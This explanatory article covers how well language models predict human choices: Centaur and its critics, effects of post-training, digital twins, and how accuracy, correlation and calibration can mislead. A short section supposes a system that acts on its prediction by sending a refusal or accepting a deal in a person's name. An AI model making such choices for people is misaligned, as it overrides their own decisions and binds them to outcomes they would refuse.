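# Can an AI trained on human writing predict people's choices, and what follows if it acts on its predictions?

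## What it means to predict a person's choice

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, most of it from the web. That writing is full of people accepting offers, turning down jobs, explaining their votes and complaining about what they bought, so a model that learns to continue text well also learns a good deal about what people tend to do. Researchers now describe a decision to the model and treat its answer as a prediction of what a person would choose.

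Companies already sell panels of synthetic survey respondents. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) lists simile.ai among them and reports that the company raised 100 million dollars in February 2026.

A prediction is a statement of what a person will choose, with a stated or implied probability. "Maria will turn the offer down" is a prediction, and so is "there is a 70 per cent chance that Maria will turn the offer down".

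### From the next word to a choice

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the mechanism with the opening words "So long and thanks for". In their simplified version, with a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes a fresh set for the position after that. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

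Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.82 for a word that was given a probability of 0.44, and about 2.53 for a word that was given 0.08. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the average penalty across the whole text.

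Turning this into a prediction of a choice takes no new machinery. The researcher writes the decision out as text, stops at the point where the person's answer would stand, and reads off the probabilities of the possible answers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. Their prompt (the text they gave the model) contained the rules, the person's role and everything the players had said so far. It ended just before the person's decision. They then took the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to add up to one:

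$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{"accept"})}{p(\text{"accept"}) + p(\text{"reject"})}$$

Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.63 and "reject" 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 on other words. Dividing 0.63 by the two answers' total of 0.90 gives a predicted 70 per cent chance that the person accepts. This rescaling is reliable only when the remainder is small. If "accept" had 0.07 and "reject" 0.03, the formula would still return 70 per cent, though the model had put nine tenths of its probability on something else. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped comparisons in which a model put, on average, less than 80 per cent of its probability on the allowed answers.

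The choice to predict can be any decision that can be put into words, including the decisions in a whole session of a psychology experiment. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of such sessions transcribed line by line.

Researchers can also ask a model to state a probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, described respondents to the US census in short sentences (sex, age and so on) and had models predict facts such as whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars. In one version they read the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A and B, and in the other they asked the model to write down the probability. The two methods can give different probabilities, and one can be reliable where the other is not, so "the model's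 prediction" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the method.

### Base models, personas and digital twins

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Post-training turns a base model into a helpful assistant, like the ones most people use, or a reasoning model. Developers first train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. They then show it pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and reward it for producing responses like those people preferred. For reasoning models, they also train it on problems worked through step by step to a correct answer.

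This matters for prediction because a base model is trained to predict what people wrote, while post-training favours responses that people approve of or that are correct. Shapira and colleagues relate this difference to a long-standing distinction in economics and psychology between normative theories of how people should act and descriptive accounts of how they do act. People bluff, hold grudges and turn down money out of spite, and a model shaped by approval may underestimate how often they do so.

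Neither kind of model starts with any information about Maria, so somebody has to supply some before it can predict *her* choice. A persona is a description of a person given to the model so that it answers as that person would. It can be a line of demographics, the transcript of an interview or a long list of the person's earlier answers. Binz and colleagues, for example, preceded each experiment with a short mock interview in which an interviewer asks the participant's age and the participant answers "35".

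A digital twin is a model set up with detailed data about one real person to predict that person's answers or choices. The name comes from manufacturing, where it meant a virtual replica of a physical system (*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, 2026). A digital twin of a person is usually simpler than the name suggests. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues used the same ordinary commercial model for everyone and pasted each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt.

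Kinzinger and Hartmann distinguish a twin from a thin demographic persona by whom each represents. A persona such as "a woman of 45 with a degree who votes Conservative" fits very many people, and the model's answer represents that whole segment. A twin represents one person. A researcher can combine twins into any segment, but she can't work out each person's answer from the segment's answer.

### Three targets

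"Can it predict what people choose?" runs together three different targets.

One target of prediction is the average answer to a question, or item mean, for example that 80 per cent of people accept the offer, or that the mean rating is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Another is the spread of answers in the population. The mean is 4 if everyone answers 4, but also if half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 7. (With a yes-or-no question, the average determines the spread, which is one reason the difference is hard to see in simple examples.) The last target is the answer of one named person.

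*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows the difference between predicting a group's answers and predicting each person's by shuffling the predictions for one question so that each is assigned to a different person. The average and spread stay the same, but the predictions are no longer linked to the people they were about. So if the shuffled predictions do as well on a test as the originals, the test doesn't measure whether the model predicts individuals.

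Many published tests are of that kind. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used such predictions and found that 35 checked only the average and another 11 checked the spread. Only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, and all 6 used measures that can give a high score even when every participant gets the same prediction.

A system can score well by making the same prediction for everyone. Suppose ten people receive the same offer, and eight accept while two refuse. A system that always predicts "accept" is right 8 times in 10, but its predictions give no information about who will refuse.

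### Accuracy, correlation and calibration

The same ten people can show how the three most common measures in this field differ. Suppose four systems predict their choices. The first predicts with certainty that everyone will accept. The second gives everyone an 80 per cent chance of accepting. The third divides the ten into two groups of five, and gives each person in one group a 100 per cent chance and each person in the other, which includes both refusers, a 60 per cent chance. The fourth picks two people at random as the refusers.

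| System | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accept" for all, with certainty | 80% | none | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 80% for all | 80% | none | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% for five, 60% for five | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Two refusers named at random (on average) | 68% | 0 | 32 points | 0.32 |

**Accuracy** is the share of predictions that come true, counting any probability above one half as "accept". The top three systems are equally accurate, although one has narrowed the possible refusers to five people and the other two have not narrowed them at all. The random namer predicts exactly the right totals, eight acceptances and two refusals, but is the least accurate of the four. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the literature on simulated respondents, where a better match to the spread of answers can lower the accuracy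 of single predictions.

For answers on a scale, researchers usually measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the prediction and the answer by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure makes predictions look better than they are. Peng and colleagues found that answers drawn at random scored 0.629 across the questions in their studies. An accuracy of 0.7 therefore means little without knowing the score for random answers or, better still, for predicting the average answer to each question.

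**Correlation across people** takes one question at a time and measures whether the people with higher predictions are also the people with higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1. A prediction that is the same for everyone can't earn anything on it, which makes it the measure suited to the named person. The words "across people" matter, because one can also compute a correlation across questions for a single person, and that figure is much easier to push up. Nearly everybody rates being paid on time above being stuck in traffic. A system that supplied only the average answer to each question would get that pattern right for Maria, and for nearly anyone else. Individual accuracy, in the sense that matters for a digital twin, is how well predictions track the ways one person differs from the average, question by question. (Peng and colleagues use the similar phrase "individual-level accuracy"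 for the closeness measure, on which a flat prediction can do well.)

Correlation has its own blind spot, which is the level. Predictions that are all two points too low can correlate perfectly with the answers.

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often predictions made with that confidence come true. Of all the people to whom a well-calibrated system gives a 70 per cent chance of accepting, 70 per cent accept. Cruz and colleagues write the condition as

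$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = r) = r$$

where $f(X)$ is the probability the system gives to a person with description $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the person accepts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the two sides, with each group of predictions weighted by its size. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, this is a property of a population of predictions. Giving everybody 80 per cent satisfies it perfectly. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and what happened, is lower for better predictions. It rewards calibration and telling people apart together, which is why it ranks the top three systems where accuracy could not.

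A system can also rank people well but be badly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found this in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On many tasks, its probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, but they often still put people in a useful order.

Post-training makes calibration worse, at least for the probabilities inside the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that base models generally have well-calibrated next-word probabilities and that post-training degrades them considerably. But even base models were poorly calibrated on questions about people. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models, now old, on the census questions and found that base models overstated the uncertainty, while post-trained ones were overconfident. Asking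 the post-trained models to state a probability in their answer helped. Calibration is harder on these questions than on a quiz because the description of a person doesn't settle the answer. Two people of the same age, sex and schooling can have very different incomes, and a good prediction has to reflect that.

### Predicting, recommending and acting

A system that has computed a 70 per cent chance that Maria will refuse the offer can report that number. It can also recommend a choice, perhaps that she accept because the money is good, or it can send the refusal in her name.

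A prediction is good if it matches what Maria does, even when what she does is foolish, whereas a recommendation can be excellent even if she ignores it. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that plays a game at equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, would predict real players poorly, because they depart from equilibrium in regular ways. So skill at giving advice or playing a game is weak evidence of skill at predicting what people will do.

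A system that acts in a person's place goes further than predicting, because it makes the choice even when its prediction is wrong. Peng and colleagues list negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the proposed uses of digital twins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that software agents increasingly act on the outputs of language models without anyone reading them first, and that in such chains confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. In the ten-person case, a system that accepted on everyone's behalf would bind two people to a deal they would have refused. An operator who knew the system was calibrated at 80 per cent could expect about two such people, but could not tell from that which two.

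That leaves two questions. The first is how accurately a model trained on human writing can predict people's choices, both on average and individually, and what limits that accuracy. The second is what harms or benefits result when a system acts on its prediction instead of leaving the decision to the person.

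## Predicting what people choose on average

The best evidence that one system can predict choices across many kinds of task comes from Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and further trained it on their dataset Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out each person's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next.

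The researchers left the original network unchanged and added adjustable numbers, 0.15 per cent as many as it already had. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. It penalised poor predictions only of participants' responses, so it improved the prediction of their choices and not of the experimenters' wording.

### How well Centaur predicts

The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. For each choice, Centaur received the transcript up to that point, including the person's earlier choices, and assigned a probability to what the person did next. The score is the average, over all choices, of the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, so lower is better. A model that gives even odds to two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the same as a model that gave a probability of 64 per cent to every choice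 people made.

The researchers compared this with 14 older cognitive and statistical models, most of which handle one kind of task. A typical example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning from reward. It keeps a running value $V$ for each option and, after each reward $r$, moves that value part of the way towards what the person received:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, an option's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after a reward of 1, then falls to 0.375 if the next try gives no reward. The model then assigns the higher choice probability to the option with the higher value.

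The older models averaged 0.56, equivalent to a probability of 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, so a model trained on general text came within 0.02 of models that psychologists had designed for these tasks and the researchers had fitted to data from these experiments.

The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, then test it on that participant's later choices. Here the older models had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a new person by reading that person's earlier choices.

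A good score also doesn't show that a model predicts individuals accurately, even though the score uses each person's own responses. A model can score well by learning what people usually do in a situation and continuing any run of choices in the transcript. Psych-101 doesn't represent everyone, because it leans strongly towards participants from Western, educated and rich countries. It also leaves out experiments that don't fit into words.

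Predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in the training data. In the "two-step task", participants choose between spaceships that fly to foreign planets in search of treasure. One new experiment changed only the story, replacing the spaceships with magic carpets. Another, Maggie's farm, changed the structure by offering three options where the closest training experiment offered two. It is a "bandit" task, in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the best reward. The last tested logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test. The researchers had deliberately kept every study of logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

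| Test | Centaur | Llama | Older cognitive model | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| New structure (Maggie's farm) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | varies |

Centaur did better than plain Llama each time. The rows can't be compared with each other because the tasks allow different numbers of answers. The older model's score on Maggie's farm is barely better than even odds, partly because the researchers fitted it to the two-option task and reused those parameters. That was a fair test of generalisation, but a psychologist who wanted to predict choices on Maggie's farm would first collect some data on that task.

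Centaur also predicted behaviour in six more sets of experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, that were outside its training data. A version built the same way on a much smaller Llama model did well on experiments similar to its training data but generalised less reliably.

### Habit and the task

People in long experiments often repeat what they have just done. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row is likely to press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Several critics suspected that Centaur's lead came from patterns like this.

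In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested the effects of the task description and the history of choices separately. Centaur still beat the older cognitive models when it was given no task description, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the history was removed. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way each choice depends on earlier ones.

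Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the running record of events, choices and rewards.
- They deleted everything except the choices, which left a bare string of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" at every choice and to ignore everything else.

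Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced. It beat them on two when only the key presses were left. It did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it uses the task description. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

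The three alterations don't support that conclusion equally. Centaur was trained to predict participants, and in the version with the false order, the transcript showed a participant who kept pressing keys other than J. Anyone reading it would infer that this person was ignoring the order and would expect them to keep doing so. Deleting the instructions leaves many clues. The record of a task about planting trees, for example, includes lines telling the participant how many points a tree would have earned. A careful reader could work out most of the rules from these lines.

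The result from the bare key presses is harder to explain away. Without any information about trees or points, the key presses were enough to beat models built to describe how people learn on two tasks. People do repeat and alternate their choices, and a good predictor should use those habits, so this doesn't make Centaur's predictions wrong. But it limits what we can conclude from the scores. Habit helps predict someone's fifty-first choice from the first fifty, but not their first. A company that wants to know how many customers will accept a new offer, or a government considering a new tax, needs to predict first choices.

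Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no reply by publication. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took part in neither study, told the site that the broader programme is "not refuted", because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still does best with the text intact. But he thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

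### Predicting one choice and simulating a session

A system can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it has to produce a whole session. Suppose someone picks option A 55 times, notices that it no longer gives rewards, and then picks option B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch to B, the choice that shows the person learning. If the same rule starts with A and makes every later choice itself, it never switches to B.

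Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this weakness on such a task. One option paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the two swapped. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama. But when the researchers fed Centaur's own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama switched more naturally in the sessions it generated.

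The result shows a gap between predicting and simulating. But the choices in this test came from a Rescorla–Wagner model rather than from people, so the result is only indirect evidence about how far Centaur's behaviour is from people's.

Two teams reached conflicting conclusions about another task, the horizon task, in which people choose between two options after four practice rounds, with either one free choice or six. When they have six, they try the less familiar option more often because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task by itself and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.12 points on average against 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it chose the better option in each round, and found that it did not show the difference people show between having one choice and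 six, or improve over the rounds as people do. Both findings about performance could be right, since different patterns of choice can earn the same total. The teams disagree more directly about exploration, which they measured with different statistics.

Centaur did worse still on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. People sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, which they must work out from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. A model designed for the test beat Centaur at predicting people's next choices and at producing realistic sessions. Centaur was far more likely than people to keep using the old rule after it had changed, and to stop using a rule that was still correct. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

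### Memory, reaction times and explanation

Another group of critics tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from a person's. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, which reprints a news article from Science (2025), reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and that a prompt could make it give reaction times of one millisecond.

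The digit result arises because a language model has the whole prompt available when it answers, so it can "remember" a list by copying it. *CogBattery* (2026) compared many language models with people on standard psychological tests and found the same oddity. The models scored higher than people when repeating nine digits in order (0.750 against 0.327) but lower when repeating three digits backwards (0.611 against 0.961). According to the study, such scores are not estimates of memory capacity, because the list stays in the prompt.

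To predict people's answers, though, a model has to reproduce their mistakes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a study of smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur, lists a digit-span experiment among the memory tasks in that dataset, Psych-101. Centaur was therefore trained on examples of people forgetting digits, though presumably not from lists of 256. It reproduced human answers within the range the data covered but far exceeded human ability outside it.

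The reaction-time criticism is weaker than it sounds, because Bowers tested whether Centaur could produce reaction times, which Binz and colleagues never asked it to do. Centaur failed that test. Binz and colleagues instead used Hick's law, the long-established finding that people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, and checked whether people were slower where Centaur's probabilities were more evenly spread. People were slower in those cases, and Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama's.

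*Centaur: A model without a theory* also argues that even if Centaur passed every test, predicting choices would not explain them, and cognitive scientists mainly want explanations. Binz and colleagues had already partly answered this objection by using Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, and the resulting short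 formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

That is one small experiment, but it suggests that a model nobody can interpret could be used to find which choices are predictable and therefore still need explaining. The objection about explanation matters less to somebody who only wants the prediction, although a theory gives some reason to expect a prediction to hold in new conditions.

### Why assistants predict people less well

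Most people who use a language model to predict choices use an assistant rather than Centaur. The largest test of how using an assistant affects accuracy is Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. It is also more varied than Psych-101 and includes several studies of children's development and of different cultures.

Binz and colleagues used it to compare base models with their post-trained versions in three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, predicted people less well than their base models by 0.11 on average. Reasoning models were worse by 0.14 and models adapted to process images by 0.07.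 These effects are modest, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

The post-trained models named the most common answer less often than the base models did, so overconfidence can't be the only cause of their worse scores. A model that puts 95 per cent on an answer that people give 70 per cent of the time gets a worse score for being too sure, but it has still picked the most common answer.

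The gap is also growing. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer base models predict people better than older ones, but the best predictor in the comparison was the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, an older generation. The developers have not released base models that large for the newest generations. So the latest assistant is not necessarily the best model for predicting people.

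The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

Research on choices under risk fits that explanation. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of several assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. Its standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A 60 per cent chance of 100 pounds has an expected value of 60 pounds, so by this standard everyone should prefer it to a certain 50 pounds, but many people take the 50. The models' answers followed expected value more closely than people's choices did, whether the researchers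 asked a model to predict what people would choose or to choose as a person would.

People make a similar mistake about each other. They tend to interpret someone else's choice as rational, and the models' interpretations correlated highly with theirs. Perhaps the models learned from human writing how people explain choices, and those explanations are more orderly than the way people actually choose. The models in this study are old, and the finding may not hold in the same form for current ones, but the widening gap in Psych-201 gives little reason to think that newer assistants are free of the problem.

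Researchers often try to correct for all this by giving the model a persona. Psych-201 tested this on a large scale by putting participants' age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers before the transcript, where the dataset recorded them, and measuring whether the predictions improved. The effect was negligible, ranging from $d = -0.02$ to $d = 0.02$. It was also negligible in the developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

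For experiments like those in Psych-201, a short description of the participant does not fix a model that predicts people badly, but this result does not show that personal information is useless. The transcript already shows what the participant has done so far, so after thirty of her answers, knowing that she is 35 may add little. A persona could matter more for a first choice. Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers also get far more information than this test supplied.

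Post-training can also improve prediction if human behaviour is its target. Centaur is a post-trained model in the broad sense, and Binz and colleagues tested it on the Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. Its post-training improved prediction on those tasks by $d = 0.28$ on average, with a standard error of 0.10, which is about twice the average loss from reasoning training. This result comes closest to answering the charge that Centaur merely memorised its experiments. It does not settle the dispute about habit, because people repeat themselves in new tasks too, and the transcripts still contain their earlier choices.

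### New conditions

"How accurate is it?" has no single answer for a language model, so it helps to ask how much human data the model could replace. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure called the equivalent sample size. They train an ordinary statistical model on data from more and more people, and its error falls as the sample grows. The equivalent sample size is the $n$ at which the two errors are equal:

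$$\text{error}_{\text{statistical}}(n) = \text{error}_{\text{LLM}}$$

If the statistical model needs data from 300 households to do as well as the language model, using the language model is as useful as surveying 300 households on that question. If it needs only 10, a small survey would be better. On data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, Gao and colleagues found that language models provided a lot of information about some economic variables and much less about others. So a good result on one question is weak evidence that the model will do well on another, even within the same survey.

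Predicting how much something will change people's average answer is harder than predicting the average itself. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a policy, and 63 per cent do after reading a message in its favour. A model that predicts 61 per cent in both cases is off by at most two points, which would look very accurate in a table of average answers, but it predicts that the message has no effect. Many of the people who would most like to use these models, such as campaigners, regulators and designers of experiments, want to know the size of that effect. Accuracy on existing opinions is weak evidence that a model can predict it.

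Centaur's results on new experiments show a similar limit. It predicted choices reasonably well in the magic-carpet experiment and in the version of Maggie's farm with a third option. In both, the transcript included the participant's earlier choices, and people behaved much as they do in the experiments Centaur was trained on. It failed on the card-sorting test, where people notice that a rule has changed and stop using it, and on digit lists far longer than anyone can remember. Predictions of average choices are therefore most trustworthy when the decision is of a familiar kind, the model was trained to match behaviour, and it has real choices to condition on. For people's first response to an offer or policy unlike any before it, it is better to treat the model's average as a hypothesis and check it on a modest sample of people before relying on it.

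## Predicting what one person will choose

We can know the average answer accurately and still not know Maria's. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a language model could predict one person's answers almost as well as her own earlier answers could. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

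The researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt and told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer as that person would. They tested it on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's circumstances, habits and attitudes. The model's answer matched the person's 68.85 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for random guessing. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 0.85, so the model reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as they did themselves.

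The interviews improved the model's predictions. The same ratio was 71 per cent when the model received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and 70 per cent when it received a short self-description instead. Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense because a model cannot be expected to match an answer that the person would change two weeks later.

### The Columbia test

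In 2025 Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, published a much less favourable result. They studied people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers who built the dataset had earlier reported that its digital twins predicted people's answers 88 per cent as accurately as those people's own repeated answers did.

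Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms, whether they would share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a certain job. Each person's twin (GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in the prompt) answered the same questions. The researchers then ran the same model with less information to see what the personal data added.

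| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using more than 500 of a person's answers instead of no information about them raised accuracy by 0.014, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference in accuracy between using all the answers and using the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

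The correlation across people improved more, but only to about 0.20, which means that the twins' predictions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. (The model with no personal information scores above zero because some studies showed participants different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

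Personal data can improve the correlation without changing accuracy. Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their own lack of control over things at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given all their answers might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts them in the right order.

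Changing the set-up made little difference to the result. Making the model's answers less random raised the correlation to 0.232, the highest of any version. Centaur and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and describe five distortions:

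- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of its own human.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of the model that had only demographics.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for some groups than for others.
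- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than the humans did, were keener on regulating fees and surcharges, and objected less to hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew the answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and did not show some well-known human biases.

There was an exception to the last of these. People tend to stay with whatever option someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment, so it could reproduce the published finding without predicting anyone's choices. A twin that passes a test made of famous experiments may therefore fail on a new question.

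### A high score without the person

Much of the gap between Park and colleagues' 85 per cent and the Columbia team's 0.20 comes from how the two results are scored rather than from differences in the technology, as a small example shows.

Suppose we want to predict four people's answers to a question on a scale from 0 to 100. We can use each person's answer to the same question a month earlier, the average of everybody's answers, or a digital twin.

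| | Answer to predict | Own earlier answer | Average for everyone | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 80 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Tom | 70 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Aisha | 50 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Share of the accuracy of people's own earlier answers | | 100% | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation across people | | 0.67 | none | 0.32 |

The twin's developer could truthfully report that it is 92 per cent as accurate as people's own earlier answers. That score doesn't show detailed knowledge of the four people, because predicting 60 for everyone gets 94 per cent. The twin does have some information about them, since it correctly puts Maria above Ben, but it also puts Aisha level with Maria and is 35 points out.

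Ahn and colleagues made this comparison with real data from four datasets: the Columbia studies, Twin-2K-500, an American election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. For each question, they used the item mean, the average of the other participants' answers, as the prediction for everybody and compared it with language models' predictions.

| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
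|---|---|---|
| Columbia studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The item mean scored highest all four times. On Twin-2K-500, people's own repeated answers scored 81.6. The twins reached 89 per cent of that score, close to the 88 per cent in the original report, while the item mean reached 93 per cent.

The item mean has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. When nobody has answered a question yet, there is no item mean, and a model's guess may be the best prediction available. But the comparison shows that these accuracy figures are not evidence of knowledge about the individual.

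The same check makes the 85 per cent less impressive, though the interviews still helped. In 2026 Park and colleagues revised their study and calculated how accurate it would be to predict the most common answer to each question for everybody. Those predictions were right 59.3 per cent of the time, on a slightly shorter list of questions where people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 75 per cent. A model with no information about Maria could therefore score about 75 per cent by predicting the most common answers, compared with 85 per cent using the interviews.

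### Splitting an answer into its parts

The correlation across people might be low because people answer partly at random. If so, no model could predict them well, and 0.20 might be close to the best possible. Ahn and colleagues tested this by dividing each answer into parts.

Take Maria's answer of 80, which is 20 above the average. Her earlier answer to the same question was 60. Suppose that if we could ask her many times, her answers would average 70, and that she tends to answer 3 points above average whatever the question. Her answer today then divides up like this:

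$$\underbrace{80}_{\text{answer}} = \underbrace{60}_{\text{item mean}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{general part}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{question-specific part}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{noise}}$$

The general part covers Maria's habits, such as preferring the top end of every scale. The question-specific part is the rest of her lasting view on this one question. She may be stricter than most people about punctuality and more relaxed than most about swearing, and we can't infer either from her general part. Noise is the part that would change if we asked her again, and it was −10 when she answered 60.

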